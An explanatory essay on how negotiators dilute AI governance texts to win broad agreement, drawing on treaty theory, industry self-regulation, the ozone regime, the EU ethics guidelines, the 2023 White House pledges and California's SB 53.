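# How the search for broad agreement dilutes AI governance, and what the diluted measures are worth

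## Two kinds of robust policy, and what it means to dilute one

AI governance is the collection of laws, international agreements and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have negotiated many such texts, often weakening a draft until no important party objected. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the Indian hosts delayed the closing declaration, which more than 70 parties had signed, because they hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximise the number," the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. He declined to disclose the declaration's contents, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*.

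People use the word "robust" for two kinds of policy. A policy is robust across stakeholders if parties who disagree about AI all find it acceptable, and robust across worlds if it is useful under many different assumptions about how AI will develop. A long list of signatures is evidence only of the first kind of robustness. The difference matters because negotiators can usually get more parties to accept a policy by diluting it, which means removing content, precision or obligation from the text.

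### Acceptable to everyone, or useful in any future

Robustness across worlds is an idea from planning under deep uncertainty, where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely each outcome is or how much it matters. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), a World Bank paper on climate planning, explains the idea with two crops. Crop A gives a steady yield in drought or heavy rain, while crop B gives a bigger harvest if the rain follows its historical pattern but fails otherwise. A farmer with savings or insurance can reasonably gamble on B, but a farmer who would be ruined by a few bad years should plant A.

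They compare options by regret, which is the value of the best option available in a given scenario minus the value of the option chosen. In their example of a government managing a forest and its floods, one plan scores highest if the climate stays as it was. In a wetter future, the same plan scores −2 while the best alternative scores 3, so its regret is 3 − (−2) = 5. The other two plans have a regret of at most 1 in all four scenarios. Officials can therefore see which plan is riskier without first agreeing on how the climate will change. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, writes that such methods aim to improve decisions rather than predictions.

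AI policy has a severe version of the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that some leaders of AI laboratories expect human-level AI within one to four years, while the median estimate in the latest large survey of researchers was 2047. The study advises governments to stop waiting for agreement on a date and ask how to prepare for a range of futures.

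Kalra and colleagues define a robust decision as one that performs well across "futures, preferences, and worldviews", which combines both kinds of robustness. Combining them does little harm in their method, because analysts test each option in many futures before the parties look for one they can agree on. Summit negotiators can reach agreement by removing whatever someone objects to, without having to test what remains.

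Independent audits show how a policy can do well across possible worlds but badly with stakeholders. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brings together writers who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade and writers who expect change at the pace of electricity or the internet. Both groups wanted independent auditors to evaluate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) regularly, and they presented their shared proposals as "sensible in any possible future world". SB 53, a Californian bill on frontier AI, would have required audits from 2030, but by September 2025 legislators had removed the requirement "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

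The same bill contains an example of the reverse. An earlier version let the state's Attorney General change, by regulation, which developers the law covered. In another concession, legislators replaced that power with a yearly report to the legislature in which the technology department recommends changes. The report is easy to accept, and it works well enough if AI changes slowly. But Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

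A policy can be robust in both ways. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) hoped to achieve this through what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do while still disagreeing about why. Their standard precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. They expect the resulting policies to last longer because the policies need not depend on any one forecast of AI's capabilities.

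But their proposal requires the parties to agree on something as concrete as a certification scheme with named safety tests. If the parties agree only that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", they end up with what Stix and Maas call the worst of both worlds, because the apparent agreement discourages further argument about principles and produces no policy.

### What each instrument can oblige anyone to do

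A declaration is a public statement of shared principles. The Department of Justice Canada describes declarations as generally non-binding, with political or moral force, and InforMEA, a reference site on environmental agreements, defines one as a formal statement of aspirations. A government that ignores a declaration may be embarrassed, and other governments may quote its words back to it, but no court will hear a case against it.

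In a voluntary commitment, a company promises certain conduct, often at a government's request. The promise can be quite specific, but the company usually judges for itself whether it has kept it. Legislators sometimes turn such promises into binding law. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a bill to codify safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

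A code of practice is closer to law. The EU code of July 2025 is voluntary, but a company that signs it gets a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show that it does so by other means. Most frontier developers signed, but Meta did not, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted.

Only a treaty binds states under international law, and it binds only those that consent. Signing usually shows that a state intends to consent, which it then does by ratifying. The European Union signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 and ratified it in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

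The legal form of a text limits what it can oblige parties to do, and the wording determines how close its obligations come to that limit. A treaty under which states need only "consider" measures may change less than a voluntary code with dates and test procedures.

### The camps and what they refuse

A camp here means a group of governments, companies or advocates that share a view of what AI policy should do. Five camps recur in these negotiations. Membership is loose, and members of one camp often vote with another.

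The United States under President Trump is the most prominent government opposed to global governance of AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that central control breeds bureaucracy, and that a focus on speculative risks protects incumbent companies and shuts developing countries out. But he endorsed a national framework and rules for particular sectors. The United States still went on to join the New Delhi declaration, along with China, the EU and the whole G7, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. This camp seems to reject only an outside body with authority over it, which a text made up of voluntary principles does not create.

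Developing countries want computing power, money, skills and some control over the AI systems they come to depend on. Vaishnaw, quoted in The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), presented the declaration as worldwide acceptance of "democratising" AI resources. India also wants sovereign control of its AI, despite relying deeply on American or Chinese technology, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026). Such governments have little reason to sign a text that deals only with the dangers of models they do not own. They also have good reason to resist rules that would make them second-tier customers.

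Safety advocates worry most about severe harms, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or the loss of human control over a system. They don't want the companies that create those risks to decide how to handle them. They push for "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, and for legislation such as SB 53, which the advocacy group Encode co-sponsored.

Rights groups focus first on the people AI already affects and on who gets a say. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) complained that the New Delhi organisers kept civil society out of the main discussions while technology executives attended. They also cited the journalist Karen Hao's criticism that OpenAI's chief executive supports only cosmetic regulation, with voluntary standards in place of legal compliance. These groups consider a closed process reason enough to refuse the resulting text,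 even if it reads well.

Developers mostly object to liability, disclosures that might expose trade secrets, and overlapping rules. Transformer reported that companies lobbying against SB 53 complained of needless paperwork and inconsistent state laws. OpenAI has since proposed that Congress adopt the substance of several state laws and then bar the states from regulating, a plan that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined. The industry disagreed over SB 53, however, with Anthropic supporting it and several industry associations opposing it.

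These refusals leave some common ground. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five American proposals from industry, academia, civil society and government. Most relied on skilled people and on good processes and frameworks, but they did not agree on which techniques best reduce the risks. It is therefore easy to draft a text that every camp can sign about training experts and sharing knowledge, and much harder to draft one about what a developer must do and who will check.

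### Seven ways to weaken a text

Dilution usually happens a few words at a time. The sentences in this table are invented.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a topic | Signatories will limit military uses of AI and share test results. | Signatories will share test results. |
| Weakening a verb | Developers will test every model for dangerous biological knowledge. | Developers will aim to test every model for dangerous biological knowledge. |
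| Adding "as appropriate" | Companies will report serious incidents to the regulator. | Companies will report serious incidents to the regulator, as appropriate. |
| Narrowing scope | Companies will assess every frontier model they build. | Companies will assess every frontier model they sell to the public. |
| Making a duty optional | Companies will give outside researchers access to their models. | Companies may give outside researchers access to their models. |
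| Postponing the detail | Companies will pause training if a model passes the limits in Annex 1. | Companies will pause training if a model passes limits that a working group will propose. |
| Removing monitoring | Companies will follow their safety policies, and an auditor will check each year. | Companies will follow their safety policies. |

A deleted topic is easy to spot if one has the earlier draft. Adding "as appropriate" is harder to notice because the duty remains in the text, but the party bound by it now decides when it applies. Removing monitoring leaves the promises unchanged but makes it harder to detect when one is broken.

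Several of these changes can also work together, as they did in SB 53. Besides dropping the audits, legislators raised the revenue threshold for the law's fullest duties from $100 million to $500 million a year, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report. Under the September text, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Transformer observed that without audits, catching a company that broke its own safety policy would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so some of those insiders are now less protected.

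### Telling dilution from a correction or a new agenda

A text can get shorter or softer for good reasons. A change counts as dilution only if an obligation was lost to gain acceptance while its supporters still wanted it. Declarations create no legal duties, so for them "obligation" has to include anything a signatory could later fail to do.

The removal of audits from SB 53 meets all three criteria. The bill lost a duty, and the committee recorded that this was done to meet opponents' concerns. Supporters also appear to have wanted audits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the governor's expert working group, had recommended third-party assessment, and in July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that put the recommendation into the bill. The sponsors kept backing the bill after the audits were removed,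 which suggests they thought the bargain worth making, though they may still have wanted audits.

Another item on the committee's list of concessions looks more like a correction. Legislators specified that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage in deciding whether a risk is catastrophic. This narrowed the law, and opponents presumably welcomed it, but probably few supporters had wanted stock market losses to count as a catastrophe.

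Liability is a less certain case of dilution. SB 1047, the predecessor that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have held large developers liable for catastrophic harms that their models caused. SB 53 has no such provision. Transformer called the newer bill watered-down and said it was designed not to spook industry critics. But the working group's report also lacked any serious discussion of liability, so Senator Wiener could say that the bill followed expert advice. Whether the omission was dilution depends on how much weight each explanation deserves.

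An agenda changes when the people in charge want something else. The summits began in 2023 with safety as their subject, and India made access and development central in 2026. If a host never proposed a safety duty, and no party made leaving it out a condition of signing, then the safety advocates lost an argument over priorities. They may have lost as much as they would have through dilution, but the remedy is different, because a negotiator who holds out for stronger wording will not bring back a subject that the host has no interest in.

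The question about motive is usually the hardest to answer because few negotiators, unlike the Californian committee, write down why they removed a phrase. Drafts help when they are available. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), for instance, is a revised New Delhi text that the Council's secretariat sent to member states with the number of participating countries still blank. Comparing drafts can show that an obligation was removed, but showing that it was removed to win a signature also requires knowing who objected to the old wording and whether they signed once it was gone.

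## Why broad agreement tends to be shallow: theory and experience before AI

One can often guess how far a text will go from how many parties have to accept it, even without knowing who objected to which phrase. Arild Underdal, a political scientist who studied fishing agreements in the north-east Atlantic, stated this in 1980 as the law of the least ambitious program. If a measure needs the consent of every significant party, and each party judges it separately from other issues, the group can adopt only what its "least enthusiastic party" will accept.

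### The least willing party sets the limit

Underdal assumed that a decision needs the consent of every state it applies to, and that each state cares only about the consequences for itself. Suppose most states on a coast want to cut their fish catch by 30 percent, but one will accept a cut of no more than 10 percent. A proposal to cut 30 percent would fail, so the others propose 10.

*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) examines exceptions to the law. Underdal had already granted that arguments, payments or political pressure can move a reluctant party. In 1998 he added that only pivotal parties, those the agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. By the same reasoning, a host who measures success by the number of signatures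 gives bargaining power to governments whose absence would make little practical difference.

Some bodies also decide by majority. European negotiations over catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity in the late 1980s and succeeded once governments could outvote the laggards. But majority voting is less common in practice than in the formal rules. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of environmental regimes in which the rules required unanimity or consensus in 47 percent of cases, but the parties used one or the other in 79 percent.

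The law fits first agreements better than later ones. Before the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, any permanent member could have blocked them. Afterwards, any permanent member could keep them in place. Unanimity therefore protects whatever rules already exist. There are none when states negotiate a first agreement, but later there may be demanding ones.

Even the order of voting can affect how ambitious an agreement is. Two states might both prefer any reform to none, but one wants an ambitious version and the other a modest one. If they vote on the ambitious version first, the cautious state vetoes it, knowing that the other will then settle for the modest one. If they vote on the modest version first, the ambitious state can veto it, knowing that the cautious state will then accept the ambitious one.

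### Five states and a common rule

An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff between a broad pact and a strict one. Five states, A to E, will accept rules on frontier AI up to strictness 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9 respectively, and they host 50, 25, 15, 5 and 5 percent of frontier development. A common rule can be only as strict as its least willing member allows. A simple score for each pact is its strictness multiplied by the percentage of development it covers.

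| Members | Strictness | Coverage | Simple score | Score if rules below 5 do nothing | Score if one uncovered developer can cause the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 2 | 100% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| B, C, D, E | 4 | 50% | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| C, D, E | 6 | 25% | 150 | 150 | 0 |

Leaving out A doubles the pact's strictness but halves its coverage, so its simple score doesn't change. Leaving out B as well makes the pact worse.

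But weak rules may do nothing. If a safety test is so easy that dangerous models pass it, requiring it everywhere protects nobody. If rules below strictness 5 have no effect, the other two pacts achieve nothing, and the pact of C, D and E moves from last place to first.

The ranking changes again if a single uncovered developer can cause the harm, for instance by releasing a model that helps people build a biological weapon. Strict rules in three states don't help if the model comes from a fourth, so only the weak pact among all five has any value.

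If both conditions hold, every pact in the table scores zero, and only changing what A and B are willing to accept can raise the score, whichever members are chosen. Negotiators who disagree about whether to seek breadth or depth may therefore have an underlying disagreement about how AI causes harm.

### What a good compliance record can hide

The simple score also works only if a stricter rule changes what the parties do. In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes reported that states mostly complied with treaties and that enforcement played little part. They thought most breaches came from unclear wording, a lack of administrative capacity or changes outside a government's control, so help and discussion would work better than punishment.

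Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the compliance record but not the conclusion drawn from it. They imagined a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have chosen easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

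One definition of a treaty's depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If state A's developers already meet a rule of strictness 2, a treaty requiring that rule has no depth for A, even though A complies with it perfectly.

Their model of a tariff agreement shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies, and as the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

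They found much the same pattern in real agreements. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers, and its successor allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. To reach consensus on a plan to protect the Mediterranean, governments removed any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

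The regulation of oil tankers is a more hopeful case. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers then complied, although the new tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry.

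Downs and colleagues picked these cases as counterexamples to a general claim, so the cases do not show how common shallow treaties are. Depth is also hard to estimate, because nobody observes what states would have done without the treaty. Some late Cold War arms treaties made deep cuts without provisions for punishment, although the collapse of the Soviet Union may explain much of that. Downs and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether states must choose between a deep agreement and a large membership.

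### Different duties for different members

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that states often don't have to choose between broad and deep agreements. He was mainly answering a 1998 paper by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in which members vote on a single policy that all must follow. If eleven states are ranked from most to least cooperative, a vote among all of them produces the policy the sixth prefers, while a vote among the first five produces the policy the third prefers. Admitting reluctant states weakens the policy for everyone only because all members must follow the same one.

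In Gilligan's own model, a treaty can set a different level for each member. In his example, five states pollute a shared sea. Without a treaty, four of them would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the four cleaner states cuts the total to about 3.5. A treaty that also includes the fifth state, and requires it to cut only from 2 to 1.34, lowers the total to about 2.2. Three of the cleaner states cut more than they did in the smaller treaty because the fifth state cuts in return.

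The same idea helps in the example of the five AI states. If each accepts rules up to its own limit, the simple score is (2 × 50) + (4 × 25) + (6 × 15) + (7 × 5) + (9 × 5) = 370, nearly twice the best score for a common rule. But if rules below strictness 5 do nothing, A and B contribute nothing and the score falls to 170, barely above the 150 for a pact of C, D and E. Different duties work well for pollution, where each tonne avoided does some good, but much less well for a danger that remains until every large developer meets a minimum standard.

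Gilligan also had to assume that the whole treaty fails if any invited state refuses to join. Without that assumption, the fifth state would do better by staying out and still getting the cleaner water. And some projects need every member to adopt the same policy. Countries that share a currency, for example, share its money supply, and European governments argued over whether a core group should adopt the common currency first.

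Treaty records partly support him. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), recorded the features of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006. Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30 percent fewer ratifications than comparable treaties without them. Monitoring and enforcement clauses made no significant difference, and treaties with procedures for settling disputes had 29 percent more ratifications.

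Help for developing countries was associated with the largest difference, an increase of 648 percent. That figure probably overstates the effect of aid, since drafters who want worldwide membership are also more likely to offer it. The finding on monitoring doesn't prove that states are comfortable with scrutiny, because Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a clause existed and could not rule out that most of these clauses are weak. Their data also leave out negotiations that failed to produce a treaty.

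The trade-off may also depend on timing. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups of states face it in their first trade agreement because their preferences differ so much. They expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements.

### Responsible Care and the trouble with self-assessment

Companies that write a common code face a similar problem, and there is unusually good data on it from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

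The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. One code required companies to keep reducing waste, which a company could in principle do by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had not expelled any company for falling short when King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

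They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that facilities had to file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. The firms that joined were dirtier than their sectors on average, and there was no sign that membership made them improve faster.

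In some models, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference stopped being statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry in this period, so a member could have reported impressive progress even if the programme had contributed nothing.

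A later study was even less favourable to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected statistically for the kinds of firm that chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

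The same researchers got the opposite result for safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about 3 serious accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69 percent reduction. This estimate is much less certain, because it is significant only at the 10 percent level and depends on a correction for which firms joined. Without that correction, member plants had more accidents than other plants.

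If both results are right, cost probably explains the difference. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs, and that much of the improvement comes from closer attention by managers. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment and, where the law does not limit the pollutant, may bring the company no profit. A code without penalties may help companies do what is already in their interest. That has some value, but the code gives them little reason to do more.

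Members also had a reason to value the programme whether or not they polluted less. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one firm did less harm to other chemical firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox had warned that an association trying to protect a shared reputation can try to change public perception instead of fixing the problem.

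They contrasted this with the American nuclear industry, whose self-regulatory institute was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. By 2002 the chemical industry was pointing out to critics that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme.

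### Who uses a human rights treaty

Human rights treaties are broad agreements, but states seldom enforce them against each other because a government loses little when another government mistreats its own citizens. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared treaty membership with practice in 166 countries over nearly forty years, in five areas of human rights law. Countries that had ratified generally behaved better than those that had not, but violations appeared to be common. In a summary for general readers, Hathaway called the overall difference not very large. On average, the practices of members of the Convention against Torture were almost indistinguishable from those of non-members.

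Such comparisons are hard to interpret because governments choose whether to ratify. A government that already respects rights can join without changing much, and one that tortures prisoners may join to improve its image. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons tried to deal with this by modelling why governments ratify before estimating what ratification changes. She argued that treaties work mainly through domestic politics. A ratified treaty can put an issue before the legislature, give lawyers something to cite in court and help campaigners to organise.

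Simmons found the clearest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Citizens of a stable democracy usually have other ways to defend their rights, and citizens of a harsh autocracy have little chance to use a treaty. *Justice Lost*, an article on repressive states, says the findings to that date mostly showed that treaties work in democracies, and raises the possibility that autocracies need more time.

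Hathaway and Simmons disagree less than they seem to, because a treaty that helps in some countries and does nothing in many others can look nearly useless on average. Their work suggests that the number of ratifications is a poor measure of a treaty's effect, which depends largely on whether anyone inside the country can use the treaty.

### From Vienna to Montreal

The best-known case of a weak agreement leading to a strong one concerns the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information. They had failed to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage ozone. The United States and several allies wanted to ban CFCs in aerosols, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity.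 The convention therefore contained no reduction targets or financial help, much as Underdal's law would predict.

But the delegates also resolved to keep negotiating, aiming to complete a protocol in 1987. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of world consumption, according to Gilligan.

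Several conditions helped. A few companies made most CFCs, so governments could count what they produced and traded. The largest manufacturers came to expect that they could sell substitutes. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for much of their transition. This arrangement fits both Gilligan's argument about different duties and the later evidence on aid. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made free-riding less attractive. Under the Vienna Convention, a three-quarters majority could adopt an amendment if consensus failed, although it still bound only the states that ratified it.

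Downs and colleagues doubted that even the Montreal Protocol was deep. They noted that most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and cited economists who thought the protocol had mainly recorded reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. This is a serious objection to the original 50 percent cut, but a weaker one to what followed, because the parties repeatedly tightened the rules until they had agreed to phase out CFCs altogether, in poor countries as well as rich ones.

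It is also hard to say how much of this the Vienna Convention caused. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica would probably have brought governments together anyway. The convention perhaps helped mainly by ensuring that they already had a forum, a shared research programme and a date for the next negotiation.

Some AI commitments have already become law, but the precedents from ozone and toxic waste apply only partly to AI. Dangerous capabilities are harder to measure than tonnes of CFCs or waste, and governments that expect military or economic power from AI have no substitute for it. Ozone loss was also gradual enough to leave time for a second agreement, while the worst harms from AI may come too quickly for that.

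## 2019 to 2023: ethics guidelines, White House pledges and the Bletchley Declaration

Negotiators were giving up content to reach agreement on AI governance well before the first AI summit. In 2018 the European Commission asked 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI, which they published on 8 April 2019. The guidelines were voluntary, so companies faced no penalty for ignoring them.

### How red lines became concerns

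Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member of the group. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", or things nobody in Europe should do with AI. As Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines*, they held workshops and drew up a list that included scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, AI systems that hide what they are, and research on autonomous weapons.

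A leaked early draft had a section of red lines, applications that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. The draft that the group released for consultation in December 2018 had "critical concerns" instead. It discussed letting people opt out of citizen scoring. It also backed the European Parliament's call for meaningful human control of weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Commission Proposes Ethical Guidelines for AI* (2019). The final version does not use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". It describes "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

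Metzinger blames the industry members. Companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM supplied 23 of the 52 experts, and lobbying associations brought the industry's share to half. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Digitaleurope declined to comment. Both accounts come from people who wanted to keep the red lines, but the drafts confirm that the wording changed. They also show that the term was removed before the public consultation, so the more than 500 comments the European Commission received cannot have been the reason.

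There were reasons for softer wording besides commercial interest. In the December draft, the group admitted that its members had not agreed how much concern each of these uses raised, and it asked the public for views. In *AI at the service of society*, slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) wrote that AI was moving fast, that nobody had all the answers, and that regulation would have to adapt. He also warned of "ethics shopping", in which developers move to regions with lower standards. An absolute ban is hard to adapt, and a ban in Europe alone might move the work elsewhere.

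The group also dropped a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become intelligent enough to act independently. This time the objections came from academics, with the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatening to withdraw if the section stayed. The final text has only a footnote recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) describes working with Metzinger on passages that did not reach the final version, and shares Metzinger's disappointment.

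Both changes look like dilution, because they removed content that its supporters still wanted. Two members had made the second removal a condition of staying in the group. But the dilution was selective, as the group dropped the statements that some AI should not exist and kept detailed advice on how to develop AI. Klöver and Fanta found much of the document unusually concrete, including a recommendation that developers assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they build it.

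In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" and also the world's best text on the subject. In *Laying down the law on AI*, Access Now, one of whose staff had helped to write the guidelines, supported them only as a first step.

He worried more about "ethics washing", ethical debate that delays or replaces regulation. There was some evidence of delay, because the group had stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time. But the Commission proposed a binding AI law in 2021. The resulting AI Act bans some kinds of social scoring, so the guidelines did not keep every red line out of European law.

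### Eight pledges at the White House

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described the pledges as a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered much the same issues.

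The pledges vary greatly in how easily anyone could tell whether a company had kept them.

| Pledge | Clearest act | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models for dangerous uses and flaws ("red-teaming") | Test every major public release within scope, using some independent experts | How much testing counts as "significant attention" to each risk |
| 2. Share information on risks | Set up or join a forum for shared standards | Which information to share, and how soon |
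| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Restrict access to staff who need it and run a programme against insider threats | What makes storage "appropriately secure" |
| 4. Help outsiders report flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes | Whether the company must fix the flaws |
| 5. Identify AI-generated audio and images | Build a marking system and a tool for detecting the company's own content | The deadline, and how reliable the marks must be |
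| 6. Report publicly on models | Publish a report, including safety evaluations, for each significant new release within scope | Which dangerous capabilities are "responsible" to disclose |
| 7. Research risks to society | None | How to show that a company has "generally" empowered its safety teams or protected children |
| 8. Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | None | How much support for research and education is enough |

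Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that the pledges contained no criteria for deciding whether a company had met them, so they had to break the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own to score the companies. Some of these are easy to apply, such as whether a company offers bounties, but others are still vague, such as whether it advances privacy.

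Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has done even a specific thing it promised. Wang and colleagues point out that companies promised to publish information only under the sixth pledge, so a company could have an excellent programme against insider threats, or none, without the public knowing. The White House set up no way to monitor the promises. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some pledges called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

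Some of the clearer pledges may also have required little change. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that companies already had a financial reason to guard their weights, because training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars. By the measure that Downs and colleagues applied to treaties, a promise to do what one would do anyway has no depth. The eighth pledge, to build useful AI, is probably the shallowest. Testing for biological risks and publishing the results could delay a release or embarrass a company, so those pledges had more depth.

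Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, saw "a gaping hole" in how the pledges treated openly released models. The third pledge protects weights that a company wants to keep secret, but if a company publishes its weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Meta had released its Llama 2 model that week, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

### The scope clause and its revision

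In July the companies limited any pledge that mentioned particular models to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which they said included GPT-4 and Claude 2. As Fist noted, this left out every system no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently all specialised systems too. He thought it would be nearly impossible to sign up everyone able to build specialised systems. The seven companies, however, included most of those able to build a frontier model, so the narrow scope let a small group cover most of the problem the pledges addressed.

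But a company behind the frontier could sign the July text and perhaps never build a model it covered. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Most of them were not competing to build the world's most powerful model, so the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company had produced.

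For example, suppose the strongest model on the market has a power of 100 and a trailing company's best model has a power of 60. If the trailing company builds a model with a power of 75, the September clause covers it but the July clause does not. If the market leader releases a model with a power of 90, neither clause covers it, even if a model that powerful is dangerous.

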